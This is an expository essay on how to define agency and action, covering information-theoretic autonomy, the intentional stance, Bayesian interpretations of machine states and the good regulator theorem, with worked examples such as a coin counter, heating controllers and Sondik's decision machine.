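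*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) explains how the two measures differ when the system and the environment could each account for some regularity in the system's behaviour. I(M′; M) attributes the regularity to the system, while I(M′; M | E) attributes it to the environment. Statistics alone can't show which attribution is right. For example, the recorded states of the bit and the lamp always match, and so do those of the bit and the switch. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the parts are connected. For systems where this is known, Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal measure of autonomy.

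The table gives the values in bits once each system has been running for a few steps.

| System | H(M′) given E | I(M′; M) given E | I(M′; M) | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed memory, random start | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Sealed memory, fixed start | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Sealed randomiser | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Memory with a lamp, random start | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Bit that copies a switch | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

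### Does the definition count too much as action?

Definitions that require only independence from the environment can count a memory as acting when it continues to hold a 1, which few people would call action. They also count a sealed puddle as acting as it evaporates, if it could have started out slightly larger or smaller. Yet under these definitions, a sealed planning machine with a fixed program, a fixed starting state and no source of randomness never acts, even if it spends an hour comparing options. Dropping the requirement for an effect therefore gives the opposite result to the one wanted by anyone who hoped to count the planner, but not the puddle, as acting.

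Biehl and Polani accept that the definition would make every random event an action, which they find counterintuitive. They don't intend it to identify agents by itself, and they rely on the choice of entities and a later condition of goal-directedness to exclude noise.

Biehl proposes a criterion for choosing entities: every part of an entity must make the other parts more probable. Formally, for every way of dividing a pattern into parts,

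log₂ [ p(whole) / ( p(part 1) × p(part 2) × … ) ] > 0

We can test this criterion on two successive states, both 1. For the randomiser, the whole pattern has probability 1/4 and each part has probability 1/2. The ratio of the whole's probability to the product of the parts' probabilities is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the pattern is not an entity. For the memory with a random start, the whole has probability 1/2 and each part still has probability 1/2, so the ratio is 2 and the logarithm is 1 bit. The criterion therefore excludes the randomiser and keeps the memory, as it should if the aim is to find things that hold together. Biehl remarks that soap bubbles meet the criterion without being agents.

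The criterion doesn't exclude all noise either. In another of Biehl's small worlds, two bits keep their joint state with probability 0.97 and jump to each of the three other combinations with probability 0.01. He found two entities in this world that were identical at one step, in identical surroundings, but different at the next. Only chance could explain the difference, yet the criterion counted it as an action. Biehl considers requiring that an entity's present state help to determine its next one, but then it is unclear why one should start from entities at all. He also considers using a stricter criterion for entities, accepting random events as a kind of primitive action, and relying on goal-directedness to resolve the issue. He sees problems with all of these options.

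Neither work defines goal-directedness, so that part of the reply is unfinished. But Biehl expects it to involve a connection between what an entity perceives and what it does. If so, the one-bit memory could not be goal-directed, because it has no inputs and so perceives nothing. A system without outputs that receives signals might still be goal-directed. Randomness may also be hard to exclude. Biehl and Polani assume that independent random events don't help in reaching a goal, but admit that random number generators might be a counterexample.

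### Does action depend on what might have happened?

A different worry is that the two memories that both hold 1 are the same inside and neither affects its surroundings. They differ only in whether a history in which they held 0 was possible. If a world has deterministic laws and only one possible starting state, then only one history has a probability above zero, and nothing in that world ever acts. Biehl gave his example worlds a uniform starting distribution to cover all the histories their dynamics allow, and in the world of two unchanging bits, every action depends on that choice.

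Biehl and Polani can answer that this is correct if actions are events that no observer inside the world can predict. An observer who knew the laws and the starting state could predict the memory that always starts at 1, but no observer could predict the one that starts at random, because no information about it leaves the box. Biehl also responds to the objection that nobody experiences more than one history. He argues that anyone who models a world containing such an entity has to allow for both things it might do, so the history that doesn't happen still matters to them.

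This explains why the verdict changes with the starting state, but gives little reason to call the unpredictable memory's persistence an action. An observer's ignorance of what is in a box seems to be a fact about the observer and the walls of the box. Biehl and Polani partly accept this, saying that actions may only *appear* special to observers who can't understand what produces them. They also allow a looser notion of action, on which the same event can be an action for one observer and a predictable event for another.

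## Judging agency by outward behaviour

Biehl and Polani look for actions among the events that observers cannot predict. Dennett identifies agents by whether people can predict their behaviour well by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. It is not obvious how to apply his test to a sealed system, which has no behaviour for anyone outside to predict.

### The intentional stance

Someone who knows that Anna wants to stay dry and believes it will rain can predict that she will take an umbrella, without knowing anything about her nerves and muscles. Dennett calls this strategy the *intentional stance*. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

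*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. The first is a falling stone, which follows a parabola. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that path, so physics explains its motion better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". For the third example, a game-playing computer, the paper uses the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

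*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises Dennett as holding, roughly, that whether a system is a goal-directed agent is only a question of how well that description fits the patterns in its behaviour, and that there is no observer-independent truth about it.

### Goals and beliefs that fit a policy

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) expresses part of this idea mathematically. It defines what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent, and leaves open whether a true agent needs something more. Its account can therefore include thermostats, which some writers count as agents and others don't.

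McGregor and colleagues start from the system's policy, which may be random. They suppose that a theorist knows the whole policy, and therefore how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, but doesn't look inside the system. The theorist imagines an environment that receives the system's outputs and sends it inputs. At each step, this environment also gives or withholds a success signal, which the system cannot see. They call this environment a *teleo-environment*. It represents both a belief about how the world works and a goal of achieving success at least once.

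The theorist may attribute this belief and goal to the system if its policy is optimal for the imagined environment. The companion paper, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, states the condition as

S(π′, ε) ≤ S(π, ε) for every policy π′

where S(π, ε) is the probability that policy π achieves success at least once in the environment ε. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one. If we count the terminal voltage as an output, the two heating controllers have the same policy, so exactly the same descriptions are permissible for both.

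One such description is an environment that sends the controller random readings and gives it a 1/2 chance of success every minute, as long as its terminal has always followed the table. After the first departure from the table, success becomes impossible. The controller eventually succeeds with probability 1, whereas a device that departed from the table after three chances would succeed with probability only 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8. The controller's policy is therefore the only optimal one, and the environment *specifies* it.

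This recipe works for any deterministic policy. It treats the system as believing that any action other than the one it takes would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such a belief will rarely if ever help explain what a real agent does.

No environment can specify a random policy in this way. Suppose a device tosses a coin once and then keeps its terminal live or dead forever, depending on the result. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for "always live" and "always dead". If those are 0.8 and 0.6, the device succeeds with probability 0.7, and "always live" does better. If they are equal, all three policies tie. The device is still optimal for an environment in which success never happens, because every policy ties at zero there.

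Every system can be described in terms of goals and beliefs, though the description may be trivial, and such a description can uniquely specify a system if and only if the system is deterministic. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", since being optimal for some goal does not distinguish the behaviour of agents from that of other systems. Dennett also holds that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework leaves out this important part of his idea, and it gives no way to rank the permissible descriptions.

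A theorist who describes a system as an agent can't change that description arbitrarily over time. After each step, she can update the attributed beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the system's latest input and output, provided she also assumes that success did not occur. Suppose an agent has a 0.9 probability of having already succeeded, in which case action A would bring a second success. If it has not yet succeeded, action B would bring a first one. An agent that can't tell whether it has succeeded should choose B, because a second success is worth nothing. It should therefore act as if it had not yet succeeded, even though it probably has.

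### When only one output is possible

This framework requires at least one possible output, so a machine with no output variable doesn't quite fit it. We can represent such a machine as one whose only possible output is silence. It then has only one policy, which is to stay silent whatever the inputs, and that policy is optimal for every environment because there are no alternatives. McGregor and colleagues note that any teleo-environment specifies the policy when only one action is possible, and they set the case aside as trivial. They don't discuss sealed systems, but for an observer outside it, a sealed system is exactly this case.

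An observer who judges only by outward behaviour may permissibly say that the clock in its box wants rain, wants sunshine, or is planning a war. The same is true of the sealed puddle and the sealed planning machine. The restriction on how beliefs may change no longer rules anything out, because any beliefs the observer attributes next will also be permissible. Considering only systems with limited memory would not help, since producing no output requires no memory.

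A perfect fit between a description and a sealed system is no evidence of whether the system is an agent. By the uniqueness result, even a description in which success never happens fits the silent machine as well as any other and specifies it uniquely, which it could never do for a machine with two possible outputs. An earlier definition by McGregor, which McGregor and colleagues quote, requires instead that a system's effects on its environment be roughly rational decisions. A sealed system has no such effects, so there is nothing to judge as rational or irrational.

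The result of a behavioural test on the controller whose output has been cut depends on whether its voltage counts as behaviour. An observer who attached a voltmeter would give the controller an output again. She could instead work out the voltage from the wiring diagram. This would give her the full policy, but she would have learned it from the controller's internal structure rather than its outward behaviour.

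### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues had already proposed a way to decide when the intentional description is better. They treat "agent" and "device" as two hypotheses about where a system's outputs come from and compare them using Bayes' rule.

A device hypothesis directly gives the probability of each output after each history. An agent hypothesis names a goal and predicts that the system will choose one of the best outputs for that goal, except for a probability ε of choosing something else. Since there are many possible devices and many possible goals, Orseau and colleagues take a weighted average of the predictions on each side. They give the two sides equal prior probabilities of 1/2, which leads to

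P(agent | history) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the agents, on average, gave to the outputs that actually occurred, and M_d is the corresponding probability for the devices.

They tested the formula on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. The possible devices reacted only to their last move and the contents of the cell in front of them. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the formula showed that it was almost certainly a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis was about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. Neither hypothesis explained 100 random moves well, but the device hypothesis had a probability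 of 0.92. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* points out that these tests covered only small grid worlds.

Orseau and colleagues don't consider a system with only one possible output, but their definitions cover it. Every device must give that output a probability of 1, so M_d = 1. An agent must also choose it, because the only option is always the best one, and ε has to be 0 because there is no other output to choose by mistake. M_g is therefore also 1. The probability that the system is an agent starts at 1/2 and stays at 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 however long the observer watches. An observer who was 99% sure at the outset that the system was an agent would remain 99% sure.

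Silence is evidence about a system only if the system could have produced another output, but it can then be strong evidence. Suppose a controller's heating terminal could go live but stays dead through ten cold readings and ten warm ones. Assume that a device reacts only to the current reading, and that an agent has a single possible goal, for which the best policy is to heat after cold readings and not after warm ones. If all error rates are equally likely in advance, the formulas of Orseau and colleagues give this record a probability of 1/121 if the controller is a device and about 1 in 3.9 million if it is an agent. The record therefore favours the device hypothesis by a factor of about 32,000.

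### Pain without pain behaviour

Anyone who thinks that agency consists in fitting an intentional description of outward behaviour can't hold that there is a fact about whether the sealed planner is an agent which its behaviour fails to reveal. On their view, once all descriptions fit the behaviour equally well, there is nothing left to find out. Philosophers raised a similar problem for *logical behaviourism*, the doctrine that all talk about mental events translates into talk about actual or possible behaviour.

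Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, compares pain with polio. When doctors found the virus that causes polio, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease. Polio is the normal cause of those symptoms and doesn't consist of them. Putnam argues that pain is likewise the normal cause of wincing and groaning, and that a cause can exist without its usual effects.

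Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans", who have trained themselves never to wince or scream, though they will mention in a pleasant voice that they are in agony. After millions of years their children are born with the same self-control. He then imagines "super-super-spartans", who won't even admit to being in pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that this would disgrace his family. If this story is coherent, "he is in pain" doesn't entail any statement about behaviour, not even about what he will probably do.

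A behaviourist might object that nobody could tell super-super-spartans apart from people who feel nothing, so the story is untestable and in some sense absurd. Putnam replies that scientists could examine their brains. The scientists might discover that human brains emit a new kind of wave, which can be translated into a person's unspoken thoughts with a simple code, and then detect the same waves from the super-super-spartans. If those waves could be decoded into coherent English complaints of pain, chance would be a poor explanation.

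Putnam's appeal to detectable brain waves may work against the behaviourist, but waves that a detector outside the skull can pick up are an output. The super-super-spartans also show plenty of ordinary behaviour, such as talking. Holding back their screams is a clear case of refraining, because they could have screamed. Putnam's story therefore separates pain from pain behaviour without separating having a mind from being able to act.

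Behaviourists can also appeal to dispositions instead of actual behaviour. According to Rowland Stout, who still defends behaviourism, its central claim is that being in a certain state of mind is being disposed to behave in a certain way. A super-super-spartan who stopped caring about his family's honour would presumably scream, so he has the disposition even while he is quiet. But this description of the disposition mentions what he cares about, which is another mental state. Putnam holds that pain leads to particular behaviour only in combination with someone's beliefs, desires and ideals, so the behaviourist would have to translate all of these into behaviour too.

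### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson describes creatures that don't even have a disposition to behave. His Weather Watchers are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires. One of them may believe that clouds are gathering and want the sun to come out. But unlike the super-super-spartans, who hide their pain, the Weather Watchers have never had any way to move or signal.

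Strawson uses the Weather Watchers to argue that neither behaviour nor a disposition to behave is essential to having a mind. He includes desire, which many philosophers define as a disposition to bring about what one wants. A Weather Watcher that wants sun can instead be disposed to feel pleased when the sun appears. Paralysis suggests the same conclusion. *Consciousness, Paralysis, and Functionalism* (McGinn, 2023) holds that a conscious being might never have moved and might have no disposition to move.

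The argument assumes that experience can give a creature beliefs and desires about the weather without action. Strawson, in *'Mental'*, an earlier chapter of the same book, defines a mental being as one capable of experience, and he says he is expounding an intuition, not arguing for it. He describes a machine with a round hole and a square hole that sorts shapes into two boxes. The machine shares this ability with us, but most people would deny that it has a mind, because they assume it experiences nothing. Readers who already think experience is what matters will find the Weather Watchers easy to accept. Someone who thinks a desire is partly a readiness to act will say that Strawson has described creatures with feelings about the weather and merely called some of those feelings desires.

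A behaviourist could reply that a Weather Watcher who wants sunshine would move into the sun if it had legs, but that depends on how someone attached the legs. The same internal state could drive it into the sun or into the shade, just as the same voltage can run a heater or a cooler. A paralysed person's damaged nerves show which repair would restore her movement. A Weather Watcher never had any such connections, so there is no fact about what it would do until someone chooses how to connect the legs.

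Functionalists are in a better position, because they don't define mental states by behaviour alone. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes functionalism roughly as the view that a mental state is a disposition to act in certain ways and to have certain other mental states, given certain sensory inputs and mental states. Taken literally, this still includes acting, but a functionalist could drop that part for creatures without limbs and rely on the links between sensory inputs and mental states. For example, the sight of clouds produces a belief about rain, which produces disappointment in a Weather Watcher who wanted sun.

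Internal effects may not be enough to distinguish wanting from dreading. Suppose one Weather Watcher longs for the sun and another dreads it. Animals would show this difference by seeking sun or shade. Since Weather Watchers cannot move, the functionalist has to say that sunshine pleases the first and distresses the second, and then explain what makes one state pleasure and the other distress when neither leads to approach or avoidance. If pleasure had exactly the same causes and effects in the first mind as distress had in the second, the two minds would have the same functional organisation. The functionalist would then have to find some further difference in how pleasure and distress affect thought, or deny that the Weather Watchers differ. Strawson can say that pleasure and distress simply feel different. McGinn would agree that internal effects are not enough, since he thinks "mental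 paralysis" could remove these as well.

Even if Strawson is right that the Weather Watchers have minds, it doesn't follow that they act. They can't move, so they can't refrain from moving either. A Weather Watcher who wants the sun to come out and is pleased when it does may be no more active than someone enjoying a film. The Weather Watchers act only if some of their thinking is something they *do*. One might spend the afternoon working out whether a storm will reach it, rechecking the calculation when it suspects a mistake, while the same forecast might simply come to mind in another. If either acts, it is the first, but an observer who knows only their outward behaviour has no reason to treat them differently.

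## Reading internal states as beliefs

The two forecasting Weather Watchers can be told apart only by looking at what happens inside them. This can be true even of systems that move. In *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015) simulated an agent on a ring of 16 cells, where its only information about its location came from a one-bit chemical sensor. They interpreted each state of its "brain" as encoding a probability for every cell. Agents that updated these probabilities crudely departed further from Bayes' rule than agents that updated them carefully, but both spent their time in much the same places.

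*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) develops an approach that assigns beliefs to a system's internal states. The system doesn't need outputs, but the approach requires knowing how its internal states change, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption. In their later work on the intentional stance, McGregor and colleagues contrast this approach with their own, which interprets outward behaviour.

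### Interpretation maps and models

An interpretation of a machine has two parts. The *interpretation map* ψ assigns each internal state m a probability distribution over a hidden state, so a machine in state m gives probability ψ(h | m) to the possibility h. The *model* describes how the hidden state changes and how it produces the machine's inputs. The hidden state need not exist, because it is part of the interpretation.

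The simplest case is a hidden state that never changes, such as the bias of a coin. The model then only has to give φ(i | h), the probability of input i if the hidden state is h. Suppose the machine is in state m, receives i and moves to m′. The interpretation is consistent if

ψ(h | m′) = ψ(h | m) φ(i | h) / Σ ψ(g | m) φ(i | g)

where the sum runs over every possible hidden state g. The right-hand side is Bayes' rule. In words, the belief assigned to the new state must be the Bayesian posterior of the belief assigned to the old one, given the input that came in between. This must hold for every state, every input and every next state that could follow, except where the old belief gave the input a probability of zero. Virgo and colleagues prove that if a deterministic machine meets the condition at each step, its beliefs are also the right ones after any sequence of such inputs, given the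 model and the starting belief.

### A counter that compares two coins

One example is a machine that observes coin flips and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails.

Suppose we interpret the counter as deciding between a coin that lands heads 2/3 of the time and one that lands heads 1/3 of the time, with equal odds at a count of 0. A head is twice as likely from the first coin, so each head doubles the odds in its favour and each tail halves them. A count of 2 therefore means odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. If a tail comes next, Bayes' rule gives

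(0.8 × 1/3) / (0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3) = 2/3

and 2/3 is what the interpretation assigns to a count of 1. Ten heads and eight tails also give odds of 4 to 1, so the counter loses nothing that matters here by not storing the number of flips.

Virgo and colleagues use biases of 3/4 and 1/4 instead. Each head then triples the odds, so a count of 2 means odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. Both interpretations are consistent.

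| Count | Probability of the heads-heavy coin, biases 2/3 and 1/3 | Probability of the heads-heavy coin, biases 3/4 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

This reading doesn't work for every pair of coins. If the choice is between a coin with a 2/3 chance of heads and a fair coin, a head multiplies the odds by 4/3 and a tail multiplies them by 2/3. One of each multiplies the odds by 8/9 but returns the counter to its starting state, and one state can't represent two different beliefs.

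Another of their machines counts heads and tails separately. We can interpret it as estimating a bias that could be anywhere between 0 and 1. If every bias is equally likely at the start, its estimate is 3/4 after two heads, but 11/20 after ten heads and eight tails. We can't interpret the difference counter this way, because both histories leave it at 2. The information a machine stores limits which beliefs we can consistently assign to it.

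### Consistent but false beliefs

The consistency condition doesn't mention the environment. Suppose the coin is actually fair. After 100 flips the count is on average about 8 away from zero, and under the 2/3 and 1/3 interpretation a count of 8 means odds of 256 to 1. That interpretation attributes to the counter more than 99% confidence in a bias the coin doesn't have. The counter's updates follow Bayes' rule at every flip, but the model attributed to it leaves out fair coins.

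The inputs need not come from a coin. Virgo and colleagues point out that an interpretation can treat the inputs as independent when they are actually correlated. McGregor and colleagues had already observed that their analysis of the simulated ring would still apply if something like Descartes' "malicious demon" supplied the inputs.

This is why the two heating controllers allow the same interpretations. To interpret them, we need a hidden state that changes over time. Let κ(h′, i | h) be the probability that the hidden state moves from h to h′ and produces input i. The general condition is

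ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ κ(h′, i | h) ψ(h | m) / Σ κ(g, i | h) ψ(h | m)

where the upper sum runs over h and the lower one over h and g. Suppose the hidden state records whether the last reading other than "mild" was cold or warm, and the model makes all three readings equally likely at each step. We can then interpret "heat" as certainty that it was cold and "off" as certainty that it was warm. A warm reading changes both the setting and the correct belief, and a mild one changes neither. This interpretation is consistent for both controllers, and once either has had a cold or warm reading, the belief is true.

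A clock in a sealed box has no inputs, but we can represent it as receiving the same uninformative input at every step. We can then interpret each position of its hands as certainty about where the sun is, under a model in which the sun circles steadily. This interpretation is consistent even if the clock is six hours wrong.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, found a similar case in control theory. The internal model principle holds that, under certain assumptions, a controller that counteracts disturbances contains a model of what causes them. In the version they study, the controller stops responding to its inputs once it has reached its target. They show that its states then have a consistent interpretation as beliefs about a hidden state, using sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. This interpretation is limited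 because the beliefs change to track the hidden state without being affected by any input.

### Taking the model from the true environment

The free energy literature also treats internal states as encoding beliefs, but the versions that Virgo and colleagues examined in 2021 derive the model from the actual environment. These versions assume that the system and its surroundings have a *stationary distribution*, a pattern of probabilities that does not change over time. This distribution determines which external states tend to occur with which sensory states, and that relationship serves as the model. Each internal state encodes a bell-shaped distribution centred on the external state that typically accompanies it.

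Biehl and Virgo point out that a model obtained in this way can't differ from the true environment. Similarly, one could say that a count of 2 means a probability of 0.8 in a workshop that makes coins with biases of 2/3 and 1/3, and 0.9 in one where the biases are 3/4 and 1/4. Strictly, the derivation doesn't apply to the difference counter, because its count never settles into a stationary pattern. This approach would explain why one interpretation is better than another. But if someone moved the counter from one workshop to the other, its beliefs would change without any change inside it, and we could no longer say that it was reasoning with the wrong model.

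Virgo and colleagues want to allow for that kind of error. They suggest that the free energy literature may still contain an important idea, that the best model is the one closest to the true environment. One could use this idea to choose among consistent interpretations without making it a requirement for consistency. Biehl and Virgo note that a 2022 paper by Thomas Parr has since allowed for an independently chosen model in a setting closer to the free energy principle.

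### Why noise rules out most interpretations

Suppose the controller's relay fails to close on one cold reading in a hundred. A cold reading while the controller is "off" can then either switch it to "on" or leave it "off". If it stays "off", the interpretation is no longer consistent, because "off" stands for certainty that the last non-mild reading was warm, and the correct belief is that it was cold. A more reliable relay doesn't restore consistency unless it never fails, because when the states and inputs are discrete, consistency depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are.

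If a finite machine can go from any state to any other under any input, it has only trivial interpretations, in which every state carries the same belief. This is because the belief assigned to any state must give at least one input a positive probability. After that input the machine could be in any state, so every state must carry the same posterior. A non-trivial interpretation therefore requires some transitions to be impossible, but that isn't always enough. For example, a machine with three states in a ring, which at each tick either stays put or moves one place forward, can't make some transitions, but its states must still all carry the same belief.

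Inputs that the machine is certain it won't receive are an exception. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine with three states. One is interpreted as undecided between two hypotheses, and the other two are each interpreted as certain of one of them. If the machine is in a certain state and receives an input that contradicts it, the machine may jump at random without making the interpretation inconsistent, because Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to believe after an event with probability zero. They compare this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction, and consider stricter rules that would cover such inputs.

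The result about noise is a problem for physical systems, because heat or stray radiation could probably flip almost any state of a real device into any other, however rarely. An exact description of the device would then allow only trivial interpretations. One can ignore such tiny probabilities, just as one ignores the leaks of a nearly sealed box, but then the beliefs belong to an idealised description of the device. A condition that tolerates small errors would be better. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate inference, but they don't provide one.

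### Who chooses the interpretation

Measuring how a machine's states change can show whether an interpretation is consistent, but not which of several consistent interpretations is correct. The difference counter can be interpreted in even more ways than the two pairs of coins suggest, because the starting odds are also a choice. With biases of 2/3 and 1/3 and odds of 1 to 4 at a count of 0, a count of 2 means that the two coins are equally likely. Changing the starting odds can make a count of 2 stand for any probability between 0 and 1, because the dynamics require only that each head multiplies the odds by a fixed factor and each tail divides them by the same factor.

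In 2021 Virgo and colleagues left open whether something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention or its evolutionary history, could pick out one interpretation. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues say more explicitly that the observer chooses the interpretation. Their theorem revises Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 claim that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

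The observer first chooses a *good set*, the combined states of system and environment that count as success. The system is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty *regulating set*, which system and environment never leave once they are in it. The system's belief in a given state is the set of environment states that accompany that state in the regulating set. An update is consistent if the new belief includes everything that the old belief, the output and the input leave possible. It may include more, so the system may forget. The theorem is that a system is a good regulator exactly when we can interpret it as having consistent beliefs about that environment, according to which its goal is always met.

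For the connected controller, suppose the room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermometer reads "cold" at 18 degrees or below and "warm" at 22 or above, and the controller succeeds if the room stays between 18 and 22. One regulating set pairs "heat" with 18 to 21 degrees and "off" with 19 to 22. So in "heat" the controller believes the room is between 18 and 21 degrees. A warm reading leaves 22 as the only possibility, but the controller then switches to "off" and its belief widens to 19 to 22.

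The cut controller in the sunlit room passes the same test. If the sun warms the room exactly when the heater would have, the same temperatures and settings form a regulating set. We can then interpret the "heat" setting as including the belief that the sun is warming the room. The cut controller counts as a good regulator because the definition requires only that the room stays comfortable, not that the controller keeps it so. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition treats agent and environment almost symmetrically, and that calling one of them the regulator is a stance the observer takes. So we can use the theorem to assign beliefs to a sealed system, but not to show that the system regulates anything in the ordinary sense.

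Some of these beliefs are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which they treat as having one state, one input and one output. The doorstop counts as a good regulator, but its belief can never change, whereas a detective's beliefs depend on the clues she finds.

The observer must choose where to draw the system's boundary, what goal to attribute to it and which regulating set to use, and another observer could choose differently. But Virgo and colleagues hold that the patterns in a system's dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. An observer can't make the difference counter compare a fair coin with a 2/3 coin just by deciding to see it that way. They mention that scoring the possible choices, or giving priority to goals such as an organism's survival, might reduce the observer's role.

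A system with consistent beliefs need not be an agent. Biehl and Virgo call a machine that only updates beliefs a *reasoner*, because it has no goals and takes no actions. The difference counter can be 80% sure about a coin without acting on that belief, and its interpretation so far does not represent it as trying to. Biehl and Virgo therefore extend the interpretation to include modelled actions, which influence the hidden state.

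## Reading internal states as interventions

A navigator estimating her ship's position in fog has to account for her own actions, unlike an astronomer tracking a comet, who can't affect its path. The ship's position in an hour depends on the course she orders, so each new estimate has to combine the previous one, her order, and whatever she sees or hears next. If the speaking tube to the helmsman is blocked and she doesn't know it, she will keep updating her chart as though the ship were following her orders. Someone who later found the chart could work out those orders from the plotted positions.

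Biehl and Virgo define a kind of interpretation that lets us read a machine's states as we might read that chart, even if the machine cannot send an order.

### Adding an influence to the model

They call it a *consistent Bayesian influenced filtering interpretation*, and it has five parts:

- a set H of hidden states, such as the possible positions of the ship
- a set A of modelled actions, such as the possible orders
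- an interpretation map ψ, which assigns a probability ψ(h | m) to each hidden state h when the machine is in state m
- an action function α, which assigns a modelled action α(m) to each machine state m
- a model κ, which gives the probability κ(h′, i | h, a) that the hidden state moves from h to h′ and produces input i if the action is a

Suppose the machine is in state m, receives input i and can then move to m′. The interpretation is consistent if

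ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ κ(h′, i | h, α(m)) ψ(h | m) / Σ κ(g, i | h, α(m)) ψ(h | m)

where the upper sum runs over h and the lower one over h and g. In words, imagine someone who holds the belief assigned to the old state, performs the action assigned to the old state, and then receives the input. The belief assigned to the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives her. As before, this has to hold for every possible transition, except after inputs that the old belief and action made impossible. If A contains only one action, α(m) never varies and we are back to the condition for beliefs alone.

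The action enters this equation only through κ, so it affects what the machine should expect next but not the belief ψ(h | m) about the present. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a paper on models that interact with their surroundings, explains that this is the right way to treat one's own actions because they are interventions, which give evidence about what follows them but not about what came before. If a neighbour lights a fire, I have some evidence that her house was cold, but if I light one, I learn nothing new about how cold my house was, though I can now expect it to get warmer. A system that treated its own actions as evidence about the past would draw false conclusions from them.

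The definition refers to the machine's states, inputs and update rule, but not its outputs, so a machine without outputs can satisfy it. Biehl and Virgo nevertheless put such a machine's "actions" in quotation marks and say that they "remain confined to the interpretation". If a machine does have outputs, we can use them as the modelled actions, but we don't have to. For example, we could interpret a machine as steering a ship even if its outputs were wired to a doorbell.

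### Sondik's machine with its output removed

Biehl and Virgo's worked example comes from a decision problem with two hidden states at the end of Sondik's 1978 paper *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*. They turn the problem's solution into a machine whose state m can be any number from 0 to 1. The machine receives input 1 or 2 at each step. It outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise, and one of four formulas gives its next state.

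| Current state | Next state after input 1 | Next state after input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| m below 0.1188 | 15/(6m + 20) − 1/2 | 2 − 20/(15 − 3m) |
| m at or above 0.1188 | 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60) | 12/(40 − 5m) − 1/5 |

These formulas don't refer to beliefs or actions, and a pocket calculator could evaluate them. The interpretation treats m as the probability that the hidden state is 1, and the machine's output as an action that influences that state. Its model consists of the following probabilities.

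| Probability | Under action 1 | Under action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state 1 stays 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Hidden state 2 becomes 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Input 1, if the new hidden state is 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Input 1, if the new hidden state is 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If we delete the output, the machine keeps its states, its inputs, its four formulas and the threshold at 0.1188. We can also keep the interpretation, with α(m) = 1 below the threshold and α(m) = 2 at or above it. Biehl and Virgo don't carry out this deletion themselves, but the interpretation stays consistent because their definition doesn't use the output.

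Suppose the sealed machine is at m = 0.1, where the interpretation assigns it action 1. Before any input arrives, the probability that the next hidden state is 1 should be

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47

which leaves 0.53 for hidden state 2. If input 1 then arrives, Bayes' rule gives

(0.47 × 0.2) / (0.47 × 0.2 + 0.53 × 0.6) = 0.094 / 0.412 ≈ 0.228

The machine's own formula gives 15/20.6 − 1/2, which is also about 0.228. If input 2 arrives instead, both calculations give 0.639.

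If we had assigned action 2 to the same state, the belief should have moved to 0.610 after input 1 and to 0.104 after input 2. The machine makes neither update, so that interpretation would be inconsistent. The supposed action therefore shows in how the belief updates, much as the navigator's unsent orders show on her chart.

The trace is easiest to see near the threshold. After input 1, a machine at 0.118 moves to about 0.224, while a machine at 0.120 moves to about 0.612. These states stand for almost the same belief, and the input is the same. With this reading of m, a model without actions could not produce such a jump, because Bayes' rule would turn nearly equal beliefs into nearly equal ones. (A more elaborate hidden state might still do without actions.)

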